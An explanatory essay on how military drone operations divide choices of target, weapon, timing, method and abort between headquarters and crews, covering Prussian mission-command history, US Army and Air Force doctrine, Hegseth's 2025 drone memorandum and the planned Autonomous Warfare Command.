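# Mission command and directed control in military drone operations: who chooses the means once objectives are set

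## The choices inside a drone mission and the two ways of ordering them

Mission command and directed control are two ways of giving military orders. Under mission command, a superior states the task and its purpose and leaves the method to the subordinate, within stated limits. Under directed control, which military texts often call detailed command, headquarters also prescribes or approves how the subordinate carries out the task. Armies argued over the two long before they had aircraft. Armed drones have reopened the argument because a camera and a radio link let a distant commander watch an attack live and intervene in it, and because an enemy may cut that link.

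In an invented example, a brigade will attack an enemy platoon at a river crossing at dawn, and its commander wants the platoon short of ammunition by then. He could tell his drone company to keep supplies from reaching the crossing until 06:00, because the infantry attacks then; leave the bridge standing, because the brigade needs it; and stay away from the farmhouses on the east bank, because civilians still live there. Or he could tell it to send two drones with anti-armour charges along the northern tree line at 02:15, strike the truck parked by the culvert, and ask for approval before the final approach.

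Both orders serve the same purpose, but they lead to different actions when the truck drives off at 02:00. A crew with the first order looks for that truck or another one and carries on. A crew with the second can no longer carry out its order and must call back for instructions, which requires a working radio. The second order has the advantage if the brigade staff have just learned from an intercepted call that the truck is carrying prisoners. A crew that must ask for approval will hear this before it acts, while a crew that is free to act may not.

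Neither order is purely mission command or purely directed control, since the first forbids several things and the second still leaves the last seconds of flight to the pilot. Kikuchi (2025), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, a study of the United States Navy and Air Force, describes a trade-off between the detail in an order and the recipient's discretion. Citing the historian Martin van Creveld, Kikuchi explains that a commander who centralizes decisions reduces his own uncertainty but leaves "less certainty at the bottom", while one who delegates them has to accept more uncertainty himself.

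### Five choices

The means of a drone attack come down to five choices that the objective leaves open: the target, the drone and weapon, the timing, the method of attack, and whether to abort. (Lawyers use "means" more narrowly, for weapons.)

Choosing a target means picking one of several objects that would serve the purpose and judging whether it is what it seems, such as an ammunition truck rather than a farmer's. The choice of drone and weapon determines the size of the blast and how long the attack can still be called off. A bomber drone can hover over the road and still fly home without dropping its load. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which is small, cheap and steered through its own camera, usually destroys itself when it hits the target. Timing covers both the launch and the strike, including whether to wait until the driver has walked away or a second truck has pulled up. The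 method includes the route, the angle of approach, the number of drones and whether another follows. Aborting means calling off an attack already under way.

These choices affect one another. Whoever picks an FPV drone largely determines how late the attack can be called off, and whoever supplies a company with short-range drones limits its targets without giving any order about them.

The five choices need not all be made at one level of command. Brigade may name the truck as the target, the company's drone officer may pick the drone and the charge, and the pilot may choose the moment and the angle, while a duty officer at brigade monitors the attack and can stop it. This arrangement is mission command for timing and method but directed control for the target. An officer who claims that his force practises mission command therefore needs to specify which of the five choices he means.

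The decision to abort differs from the other choices because several people can hold it, whereas two officers cannot both have the final word on the target. Any one refusal is enough to stop an attack. The effect of silence from headquarters matters more. If the crew needs approval, silence stops the attack, but if headquarters only has a veto, the crew can go ahead. The two arrangements look almost the same on a clear link but produce opposite results under jamming, which is radio interference that cuts or degrades the link.

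### Where the objective ends and the means begin

One level's means become the objectives of the level below. If the division commander wants the whole river line, the dawn attack is a means of taking it. For the brigade commander, the attack is the objective, and cutting off the platoon's ammunition is a means. If the brigade also chooses which truck to strike, striking that truck is the brigade's means and the crew's objective, and the crew chooses only the moment, the angle and perhaps the drone. Military theorists observed long ago that winning a battle is the goal of tactics but only a means in strategy.

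This is why two people can accurately describe the same force in opposite ways. A brigade commander who hands down a list of targets thinks he is leaving the means to his crews, while a pilot who receives the list thinks headquarters has already chosen the means for him. Many disputes over who should choose the means start because each side separates objectives from means at a different level of command and assumes the other does so at the same level.

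A subordinate can also shift the line between objective and means in his own favour. The historian David Stahel notes in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* that it was not unusual for senior German officers in the Second World War to pursue operations of their own choosing and claim to be following orders "to destroy the enemy". An objective that broad leaves nearly every decision to the subordinate, whereas "hit the truck by the culvert at 02:15" leaves almost none. The rule that headquarters sets the objective and the operator chooses the means therefore settles very little until someone defines how broad the objective is.

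### Intent, rules of engagement and engagement authority

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit events. In the river example, the intent is for the platoon to run short of ammunition by dawn. If the enemy switches from trucks to boats to carry the crates across, the crew knows that boats matter too, though nobody mentioned them. Kikuchi, drawing on the United States Army's command manual, adds that the intent sets the limits within which subordinates may act. Subordinates typically need to understand the intent of commanders two levels above them, and commanders should write it themselves instead of leaving it to their staff.

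Rules of engagement are standing orders on when and against whom a force may use violence, and they apply under both mission command and directed control. A crew might judge that sinking a ferry full of villagers would block the crossing fastest. The statement of purpose alone does not rule this out, but the rules of engagement do, and a crew that is free to choose its method must still follow them.

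Engagement authority, held at a named level of command, is the formal power to approve an attack on a given target. In American usage, a joint force commander holds it and may delegate it to a subordinate. A commander can issue a broad mission order and still keep this authority. The pilot then sees the boat, knows that the intent covers it and that the rules allow an attack, and still has to call brigade for approval. An outsider can probably learn more about a crew's freedom to choose targets from who holds this authority than from the wording of the crew's orders.

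### Prussian origins

Mission command comes from the Prussian army, whose writers later called it *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". Stahel, relying on the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider, traces it to an order of 16 December 1858 in which Prussia's prince regent warned superiors against intervening too early. In the wars of 1864 to 1871, junior officers often moved without waiting for orders, and on several occasions their initiative made up for mistakes higher up. Opponents called "normal-tacticians" wanted binding, uniform procedures because they doubted that complex infantry attacks would hold together if each officer improvised. The army rejected their view in its 1888 field manual, but the theoretical debate continued until German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the drill regulations of 1906 confirmed the principle. In the 1930s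 Adolf von Schell, a German exchange officer at Fort Benning, explained it to Americans in a passage that Small Wars Journal reprints. A commander receives a mission, and "How it shall be carried out is his problem." He reasoned that only the commander on the ground can judge the conditions correctly.

Historians doubt that German practice was ever so consistent. Marco Sigg, whose research Stahel summarises, studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception. Better communications and a habit of leading from the front let superiors control their subordinates closely. In 1944 a German training chief put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so his finding may not apply to the offensives of the war's first years. Higher commanders, by contrast,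 were too independent and sometimes acted against the intent of their orders. Stahel concludes that there was no golden age of *Auftragstaktik*.

Between the wars, German officers argued over whether radio had removed the reason for giving subordinates independence, since a superior who could talk to the front no longer had to guess what was happening there. Von Schell's case for independence rested on the subordinate having the best view of the situation, but a drone pilot may see the same picture as the general, or a narrower one.

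### Three drone settings

Drone operators can have information that headquarters lacks. How much they have depends on who sees the video, how long the target stays exposed and how reliable the link is, all of which vary greatly with the kind of drone.

An FPV team works close behind the front. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles, often from just above hedge height. Commanders further back are more likely to be watching a separate reconnaissance drone circling above, which gives them a wider view but less detail on the target. A vehicle crossing open ground between two woods may be exposed for a minute or less. The drone's radio link fades as it drops behind trees or buildings, and jamming can break it earlier, so the pilot may lose the picture in the last seconds before impact. Some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead, which is immune to radio jamming but can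 snag or snap. By the time an officer at brigade has looked, asked a question and replied, a moving truck may be under cover again. The team has plenty of time to consult brigade if the target is a gun that has been in the same pit for three days.

Large remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, work under nearly opposite conditions. The crew sits in a ground station, often on another continent, and flies the aircraft over a satellite link. Intelligence analysts, legal advisers and more than one headquarters can watch the same video at once, so the crew has little information that the others lack. The aircraft can circle for many hours, so the crew usually has time to ask a question, but the chance to strike with no bystanders nearby may last only moments.

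According to Kikuchi, this kind of connection drew control of air and naval forces generally towards commanders responsible for a whole theatre of war. Networks carried target information and orders between remote command posts and aircraft and ships, and units from distant bases had to be coordinated. In Kikuchi's example, a bomber leaves the United States, refuels from a tanker that belongs to another command, comes under the tactical control of a radar aircraft watching Middle Eastern airspace, and then strikes insurgents on the ground. Its crew could hardly arrange all that alone. But the link is dependable only while nobody can attack it. Analysts widely expect China or Russia to attack American command links in a war, and Kikuchi cites this expectation as one reason both services have turned towards mission command.

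One operator can also run a group of partly autonomous drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that already carries cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to their destination without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click in a single interface and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry, which is working to spread the technology, credits the system with doubling one assault battalion's deliveries within a month but gives no underlying numbers. Combat units are also starting to give one operator several drones. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns a whole raid to a single operator to save manpower.

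An operator who switches between several drones in turn cannot watch all of them closely, so for much of the flight nobody, at headquarters or elsewhere, may be watching a given drone's video. Launching drones in sequence towards a point marked beforehand also works better against a stationary target than a moving one. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, which is a strong claim given that it also says the system relies on secure communications. Losing the signal matters less while a drone flies its route autonomously, but the operator still needs a signal for the manual phase at the end.

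The route is part of the method, and here the software, rather than headquarters or the pilot, chooses it once a person has marked the area. This matters little on a cargo run, but on a bombing raid the route determines which houses the armed drones fly over.

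## What military doctrine says about who chooses the means

The U.S. Army's Field Service Regulations of 1905 stated that an order should stress the object "and leave open the means to be employed". The Army's basic manual on command, *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), reprints the passage. Under the same passage, officers should also avoid detailed instructions when an order will take a long time to arrive and the situation may change in the meantime. This rule suits drone crews because jamming can bring back the delay that radio had mostly removed.

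### The Army's rule and its limits

The Army now defines mission command as an approach "that empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Doctrine therefore permits close supervision when a commander judges that the situation calls for it.

Commanders apply mission command through mission orders, which tell each unit who, what, when, where and why, but leave the "how" to the subordinate. A mission order can therefore fix both the target and the time of a drone strike, as in an order to destroy the truck at the culvert at 02:15 so that the enemy platoon runs short of ammunition by dawn. Only the method clearly belongs to the crew. Superiors have a say in the choice of drone, because they allocate equipment along with tasks. The crew has a stronger claim to decide whether to abort, because even in a tightly controlled operation the Army expects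 subordinates to use their initiative when their orders no longer make sense, provided they serve the commander's intent.

The Army leaves the commander to judge how tight control should be, based on factors that include the enemy, how closely units must synchronize their actions, the level of risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, the rules of engagement, and how far he can trust his subordinates' training and judgement. Crossing a river or landing troops by helicopter calls for tighter control than a pursuit does. One operation can need both tight and loose control, since the flight and landing of an air assault require exact timing and the ground fight afterwards requires less. By the same reasoning, headquarters would closely control a drone strike that has to knock out a radar minutes before helicopters pass, but would let a drone company decide for itself how to hunt supply trucks behind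 a retreating enemy. The Army does not specify how much weight each factor should carry, so two commanders could reach opposite decisions about the same drone company. By default, though, subordinates should have as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk allows.

The Army's two reasons for this default are that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of decisions. Live drone video weakens the first reason but does little to weaken the second, because a headquarters that can follow one attack perfectly cannot follow forty at once. The U.S. Army manual quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, who thought the benefit of continual personal intervention "largely illusory". He argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more than he can do.

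A commander can delegate authority over any of the five choices, but he remains responsible for what his subordinates do with it. The Army also wants the higher commander to identify and reduce risk, including ethical risk, as far as he can before he delegates. For example, he should consider the risk to a village before he lets a pilot choose among trucks near it.

Older American documents can be hard to interpret because the Army used "mission command" in several senses. After 2012 the term referred to a philosophy of leadership, a staff function and a technical system. It also replaced "command and control", though it often meant the same thing. Officers came to expect different things from it. The 2019 edition of the doctrine restored "command and control" as the general term and made mission command one approach to it.

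That edition is still the reference text, and *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an Army War College article, treats it as current doctrine. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026) reports that the centre, which was responsible for the manual, closed on 30 June 2026 and that its staff and functions moved to its parent command. The parent command's leader, Lieutenant General Jim Isenhower, promised that the doctrine would persist.

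Other Western forces have similar doctrine. The Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) favors mission command over detailed command, and NATO, Britain and Australia all name mission command as their guiding approach. ADP 6-0 implements a NATO agreement on the command of allied land forces. Western scholars generally describe Russian and Chinese command as more centralized, but that description is too broad to establish who picks the target for a particular drone.

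### From the air tasking order to distributed control

American air doctrine grew out of airmen's fear during the Second World War that dividing aircraft among organizations with separate chains of command would dilute their effect, as Mulgund explains in *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*. Their remedy was centralized control. Doctrine later added decentralized execution, the principle that units carry out centrally planned tasks with some freedom over how. The 2019 joint air doctrine publication, JP 3-30, contains the combined formula "centralized control and decentralized execution".

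In practice, commanders exercise control through the air tasking order, a schedule that usually covers one day of flying across a whole theatre of war. Staff at an air operations centre start work on it about three days ahead. They take the commander's objectives, rank the targets that would help achieve them, match aircraft and weapons to the targets, and coordinate the flights with tankers, escorts and airspace. Each squadron then receives its assigned target, aircraft type, weapons and timing. The crew works out how to fly the attack and can break it off.

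A headquarters that may be hundreds of miles away therefore makes three of the five choices (target, weapon and timing). The air tasking order can also leave the target open. A large drone such as the Reaper may receive only an area, a weapon load and a period of hours, and then circle until a ground unit or another headquarters passes it a target.

In April 2021 the Air Force replaced the old formula with "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution" and named mission command as the philosophy behind it. Mulgund, who advised the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for operations but wrote in his own name, defends the change on practical grounds. A strong enemy could attack the air operations centre and its communications. The Air Force planned to respond by scattering aircraft across small airfields, some of which could lose contact with the centre. He also argues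 that the old wording blurred the difference between command (deciding and directing) and control (planning and coordinating), and offered no way to describe a force in which one commander sets the overall plan while distant wings coordinate their own part of it.

Distributed control fills that gap by delegating planning, coordination and assessment to dispersed locations or lower headquarters. Suppose a wing of armed drones on an island loses contact with the air operations centre. Under a strict reading of the old formula, its crews could decide how to carry out the tasks in their last air tasking order, but would then have to wait. Under distributed control, the wing commander has authority, granted in advance, to select targets from a list of priorities, assign drones and weapons to them and set the times. This authority begins after twelve hours without contact and ends when contact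 returns.

A wing headquarters now chooses the target, weapon and time instead of a theatre headquarters, but the crews on the island still choose none of the three. When Air Force officers speak of distributing control, they mostly mean moving it to a headquarters nearer the fight. This arrangement helps only if the wing can still reach its aircraft. A Reaper crew that loses its satellite link loses contact with both the drone and the headquarters.

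The crew's freedom to choose the means is part of decentralized execution, which applies regardless of how widely control is distributed. Mulgund includes "command by negation", in which subordinates act as they think fit unless a superior forbids it. The crew therefore needs no approval from headquarters and can still attack if the link is jammed.

He also lists operations whose execution commanders may want to centralize, including strikes on high-value or time-sensitive targets, politically delicate operations, covert operations, offensive cyber operations and the use of nuclear weapons. The joint commander then gives up some tactical efficiency to control the strategic effects. Large armed drones became known mainly for hunting high-value individuals, so the exception has probably applied more often than the rule in much of their best-known work. Including time-sensitive targets is odd,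 since they are the most likely to escape while a crew waits for an answer.

Mulgund and the Army differ less than they seem to on when to use mission orders, which the Air Force calls mission-type orders. Mulgund thinks they work best when planners can expect their assumptions to hold, while the Army wants them because plans break down. The assumptions he has in mind, however, concern the political situation, the danger of escalation and supplies. A crew can cope with a truck that moves, but it cannot guess that a ceasefire began an hour ago. Mulgund warns that distributed control raises the risk of unintended consequences when units lose sight of changes like that.

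The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal, resilient force* announced AFDP 3-0.1, a new publication on command and control that replaced an older one and builds on the same three-part formula. Mulgund wrote that the Air Force still had to work out how the air tasking order, which sets the daily schedule, relates to mission-type orders.

### Between a shell and an aircraft

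A Reaper fits easily into air doctrine. It needs a runway, a slot in crowded airspace and usually an entry in the air tasking order. An FPV team carries its drones forward in boxes and uses each one up in a single flight, and no theatre staff could schedule thousands of such flights three days ahead. In the memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (10 July 2025), Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". He told the armed services to account for them as consumable goods and exempted them, with few exceptions, from the airworthiness requirements that apply to larger drones.

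Hegseth used "small" to mean Groups 1 and 2 in the Pentagon's classification, which cover drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The Reaper belongs to Group 5, the heaviest. Group 3 runs from 56 to 1,319 pounds, and Hegseth ordered a review of it because its breadth was affecting how American companies design their products.

Treating a drone as ammunition does not by itself give the pilot more freedom. In the artillery, an observer or a headquarters normally picks the target, a fire direction centre calculates the shot, and the gun crew fires on command. An infantryman with a grenade decides for himself when and where to throw it. An army could model its FPV teams on either the gun crew or the infantryman. FPV drones also differ from shells in that a pilot with a working link can abort the attack until shortly before impact.

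The Army's most recent guidance places attack drones at more than one level of command. *How the Army Fights*, a guide of October 2026, divides land power into four elements. One of them, "Strike", means hitting enemy forces and supplies at long and medium range before they can join the close fight. Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) reports that one-way attack drones appear under Strike, next to artillery, rockets and missiles. According to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026), the guide gives Strike to headquarters from the division up to the theatre army, and close battle to divisions and the units below them. A long-range attack drone would therefore come under a general's plan, while an FPV drone that a platoon flies in close battle would not. This division determines who plans and supplies each kind of attack,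 but who approves each target depends on engagement authority.

A manual for small drones could specify more exactly who chooses the means, but American units had to begin without one. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) described *Tactical Employment of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, numbered ATP 3-90.51, as forthcoming on 30 March 2026. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, said that most of the previous year's effort had gone into fielding drones and learning to use them, and that growing experience would show what the doctrine should contain. The Army had already revised its main operations manual in March 2025. The additions it singled out concern hiding from constant observation and meeting the enemy first with sensors or unmanned systems.

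A crew without a drone manual works from the general rules: a mission order, the rules of engagement, and whatever engagement authority its commander has kept or passed down. The Army writes its drone doctrine after watching what units do, so the division of labour that pilots and staffs are now improvising has a good chance of becoming official.

### The powers that colonels and Navy captains received

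The instructions attached to Hegseth's memorandum allow commanders at pay grade O-6 (colonels in the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps, and captains in the Navy) to buy small drones, test them, train with them and grant them "authority to operate". They do not transfer combat decisions, although the broader wording of the covering letter could give that impression. In the letter, Hegseth announced that he was delegating "authorities to procure and operate drones" from the bureaucracy to the troops, and he promised that self-imposed restrictions would no longer hinder lethality.

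An authority to operate clears a piece of equipment for use. It is unrelated to the air tasking order, which is also abbreviated ATO. A commander who grants this authority accepts that a given drone may fly in his unit, on a closed network disconnected from the Pentagon's own. Any attack still requires a lawful target and approval from someone with the power to give it.

| Power | What it permits | Who holds it for small drones under the memorandum |
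|---|---|---|
| Buying | Acquiring drones and parts that comply with the law | Colonels and Navy captains; for large purchases of American-made drones, the first general, admiral or civilian equivalent in the chain of command |
| Clearance to operate | Flying a given drone in the unit | Colonels and Navy captains; models on the Pentagon's approved "Blue List" already have clearance |
| Testing and training | Trials and exercises, including controlled tests of non-lethal autonomous drones | Colonels and Navy captains, together with the base commander for autonomous drones |
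| Arming | Fitting a weapon to the drone | Weapons boards, which must answer requests within 30 days |
| Striking | Attacking a particular target | Not covered; engagement authority and the rules of engagement still apply |

Colonels may not delegate their new powers, so a lieutenant colonel who commands a battalion must ask his superior before the battalion buys its own drone. This makes the reform less radical than its language. Hegseth also limited foreign equipment. Colonels may obtain only the minimum quantity of drones or critical parts from "covered foreign entities", a legal category aimed mainly at Chinese makers, and only for purposes such as research, testing and training.

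Hegseth rescinded two policies, from 2021 and 2022, that restricted which drones units could buy and fly. He did not change strike approval. Separate presidential rules have governed some strikes outside war zones, and Pentagon directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select targets themselves.

Even so, the memorandum affects one of the five choices, the choice of drone and weapon, because whoever buys the drones makes part of that choice months before the mission. If a colonel spends his whole budget on FPV drones, his crews will have no reusable bomber drones. Hegseth wanted to go further and let frontline troops modify drones within 24 hours, with interchangeable payloads and software updates that take hours. He also wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. A squad leader with armed drones has a means of attack that used to belong to higher levels. Whether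 he may use it on his own judgement depends on orders outside the memorandum.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In July 2026, a year after giving some buying powers to colonels, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began to centralise others. Hegseth created a single office for unmanned systems. The department's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives the office the power to direct how the services develop, buy and field those systems, including aerial drones in Groups 1 to 3 but not current major acquisition programmes.

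On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a larger body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, with "service-like authorities" over autonomous and robotic equipment. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that he wants it to combine buying with operations and link troops directly with manufacturers. He promised that decisions and money would move closer to frontline units, although the command would be a central body under a four-star commander.

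The command does not yet exist. Hegseth set 1 October 2027 as the date for establishing it and created an interim team, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it. Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement that the project's objectives are to set up the command by that date and to continue the work of the unmanned systems office while introducing a new way of buying. A temporary task force inside Special Operations Command supports the project, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. In early November, ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) still described the command as planned, while the unmanned systems office reported supplying more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to American forces in the Middle East that year.

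UA.News is only partly right that the plan requires congressional approval. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that under existing law the president can establish a combatant command without congressional approval but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. Without those powers, the command could open on time but have little of the purchasing power it was created to provide.

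The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command, for robotic warfare and led by a four-star officer. Novelly (2026) reported the proposal in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* in June, more than three months before Hegseth's speech. Greenberg Traurig finds the committee's version largely similar to Hegseth's, with its own budget line and career fields but weaker buying powers. In mid-October the provision appeared only in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill.

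Money is a more immediate obstacle. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the existing body that Hegseth expects to help launch the command. It put the request in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, rather than in the regular defence budget. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the bill's passage was in doubt by late October. Around the beginning of December, a headline published alongside Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* quoted Senator Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, as saying Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. Coons belongs to the opposition, so his view is not neutral, but by then the White House was preparing requests for another stopgap funding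 bill.

If the command does open, its clearest power will be over buying. Hegseth told a panel in October that it would become the Pentagon's main purchaser of autonomous technology, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*, which draws on Defense One reporting. The command's role in operating drones is less clear. Combatant commands normally direct forces in the field, and Mark Cancian, a defence analyst in Washington, considers one that only buys equipment an odd choice. He would prefer an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services. He said it would be "a very bad idea" for the command to take over drone operations for all the services, because drone crews have to work closely with the troops around them but would answer to someone far away.

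The plans so far suggest that such a takeover is unlikely. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the new command. Army guidance of 1 October 2026, which Greenberg Traurig summarizes, adds autonomous units to existing aviation, armoured, artillery and engineer formations. A drone crew in one of those formations would presumably use equipment bought by the new command but take orders from the formation's commander. Neither of Project Agincourt's two published objectives concerns approving strikes. If the command later receives its own forces, its four-star commander might hold engagement authority over their targets.

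## The case for leaving the means to operators and field officers

Supporters of mission command for drones mostly argue from the nature of war in general and then add reasons that apply to drones. Set out in steps, their case is this:

1. War is unpredictable, so events may overtake a detailed instruction before anyone can carry it out.
2. The people nearest the fighting notice things that reports leave out.
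3. Targets escape while crews wait for approval.
4. Jamming and enemy attacks will sometimes cut crews off from headquarters altogether.
5. The people nearest the fighting should therefore choose the means, within the limits their commander has set.

Most of these reasons count against decisions made at headquarters. Only the claim that people nearby notice more gives any reason to think a crew will choose well. The Joint Staff's *Insights and Best Practices Focus Paper* on mission command (2020), written for American commanders, makes that claim cautiously, saying that those closest to a problem "often have the best comprehension in how to solve it". Most supporters acknowledge that their case also depends on competent crews, since a crew that decides quickly but badly is no better than one that waits.

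### Dempsey on speed and distance

On 3 April 2012, General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior officer in the American armed forces, issued a white paper on mission command that is included in his *Selected Works*. After a decade of war against scattered insurgents, he expected small units to operate further apart, at a faster pace, and against enemies who would attack the technology the United States relied on. He wrote that decentralization would have to go beyond what commanders found comfortable.

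Dempsey's main concept is tempo, the ability "to operate at the speed of the problem". He borrows from John Boyd, an Air Force officer who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that makes sound decisions faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already passed. Every request for approval lengthens the cycle, and he thought that routinely passing decisions up the chain would hand the initiative to the enemy.

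Tempo also includes waiting for an opportunity to develop. A drone crew may do best to circle for ten minutes until a driver walks away from his truck. A headquarters that keeps demanding to know why nothing has happened can spoil the attack, just as slow approval can.

Dempsey also warned that a commander can use networks to reach down to the lowest level of his force and "take over the fight", under the illusion that he sees it with perfect clarity from a distance. A commander who does this makes poor decisions and damages trust, since subordinates who expect him to intervene have little reason to decide anything themselves.

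Dempsey's paper is a statement of principle and cites no battle in which delegation decided the outcome. In a footnote, he also treats "command by negation" and "centralized planning, decentralized execution" as two phrasings of one idea, although the second can leave a drone crew to choose only the method of attack.

### Late orders and broken links

Roger McDermott, a specialist in Russian military thought, applied the argument to Ukraine in August 2026. In *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, published by the Modern War Institute, he draws on Aleksandr Svechin, a Russian theorist who commanded an infantry regiment in the First World War. Svechin was concerned with what McDermott calls the last mile of command, the gap between issuing an order and getting tired, frightened and badly supplied soldiers to carry it out.

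In August 1915 higher headquarters told Svechin to hold his regiment forward and protect a neighbouring corps, but the regiment had already been withdrawing for hours when the order reached him. Division headquarters reprimanded him anyway. He later found that the division commander approved of what he had done, and that the reprimand served mainly to protect the headquarters in its dealings with the other formation.

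A live drone feed would have shown the division that the regiment was already moving, so modern equipment solves part of this problem. McDermott replies that a faster message can still be based on a mistaken picture of the situation, and that officers who can see more are more tempted to interfere. The feed also would not have changed the staff's wish to protect itself from blame.

McDermott's example of successful delegation comes from the same month. On the night of 29–30 August, with communications disrupted and the division unsure of the overall situation, Svechin's battalion commanders organized a withdrawal so well that he mostly watched. The regiment reached its new line in good order. This is Svechin's own account and concerns infantry on foot, so it illustrates the argument but does little to test it.

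In drone operations, a delay of seconds can matter. Molloy (2026), in *Organisational Evolution and Strategic Adaptation*, argues that hierarchical command may be too slow when urgent decisions need approval at several levels. Suppose a pilot's request goes through company and battalion to brigade, and each level adds thirty seconds. The pilot waits a minute and a half for an answer, while a truck crossing a gap between two woods may be in view for less than a minute. If the company commander can approve the attack, the answer takes thirty seconds and the truck is still in view. Much of the gain therefore comes from letting a field officer decide, and the need for speed does not establish that the pilot should.

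Jamming is a stronger reason to let drone teams choose their own targets, but only when it cuts a team's link to headquarters and leaves its link to the drone intact. This may happen with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. If jamming cuts the link to the drone, the pilot can't use permission to choose a target.

Supporters argue that headquarters should not control everything even while the link is good, because crews who have only ever waited for instructions will keep waiting when it breaks. Admiral Ernest King, who led American naval forces in the Atlantic, raised the same problem in a January 1941 message to the fleet, quoted in McGeehan's *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*. He objected that senior officers were telling subordinates "how as well as what to do". King warned that war would leave no time for such orders, and that officers who depended on them in peacetime were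 not learning to act on their own.

This is the main reason to delegate even when headquarters could decide as well or better. An army that delegates for this reason accepts some worse decisions now so that its crews can function later. How many it must accept depends on whether exercises can teach the same habit more safely, which King's message does not settle.

McGeehan, a U.S. Navy officer, wrote in about 2017, mainly about autonomous aircraft and vessels. He argued that detailed control defeats much of their purpose, since part of their value is that they can operate out of contact. The commander would give such a system its objective and limits in advance and then rely on its "initiative" (McGeehan's quotation marks). McGeehan admitted that a machine may handle an unfamiliar situation with less judgement than a person.

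### Equipment that changes every six weeks

Drone warfare adds a reason that Dempsey did not have in 2012. Frequencies, software and tactics go out of date so quickly that a central staff struggles to keep its instructions current. In *Winning Time*, Honcharuk (2026) compares a unit that updates its technology and tactics every six weeks with one that does so once a year. The faster unit dictates how each exchange is fought until the enemy finds a working answer, although a slower side can still compensate with mass, as he thinks Russia does. He would judge every decision by how much time it gains before the enemy adapts.

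Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, advised the first commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and built the team that created one of its brigades. He credits newcomers from civilian life with a culture of constant experiment that accepts mistakes as part of learning. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. For example, if a team's video starts breaking up over one village because the enemy has begun to jam its frequency, the team can try another frequency that evening or approach from behind a ridge. If it had to wait two months for a technical directorate's permission, the enemy would already have replaced the jammer by the time the fix was approved.

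But six weeks is far longer than anyone waits for approval of a single strike, so Honcharuk's argument applies to standing instructions about equipment and method. It strongly supports letting crews modify their drones and vary their tactics, but gives almost no reason to let them pick the target.

Fast adaptation also needs someone to collect the results, because one team's solution to jamming helps other teams only if they hear about it. Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said in Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026) that Ukraine's advantage lies in finding out what works and spreading it before the enemy adapts. To help with this, the ministry launched Mission Control in January 2026, a central system in which crews record the drone type, launch site, route and task of each mission. Central record-keeping is reasonably compatible with freedom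 to experiment, provided that headquarters does not turn each recorded success into a compulsory procedure.

### Thousands of flights a day

Supporters also argue that no headquarters could supervise so many drones. Myronenko confirmed that Ukraine produces or buys more than 5 million a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. In a July 2026 essay, Xen and Creedican expect Ukraine and Russia each to use about 20 million that year, or some 55,000 a day, but do not explain how they reached this estimate. Neither figure is a count of attacks, since some drones never reach the front and others fly many times.

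The number of flights does not by itself rule out having officers approve them. Spending five minutes on each of 14,000 flights a day would take about 1,170 hours, or 146 officers on eight-hour shifts, and an army of several hundred thousand could find that many. A single headquarters for the whole front could not usefully follow so many flights, but a brigade that launches a few dozen attacks on an ordinary day might well approve most of them.

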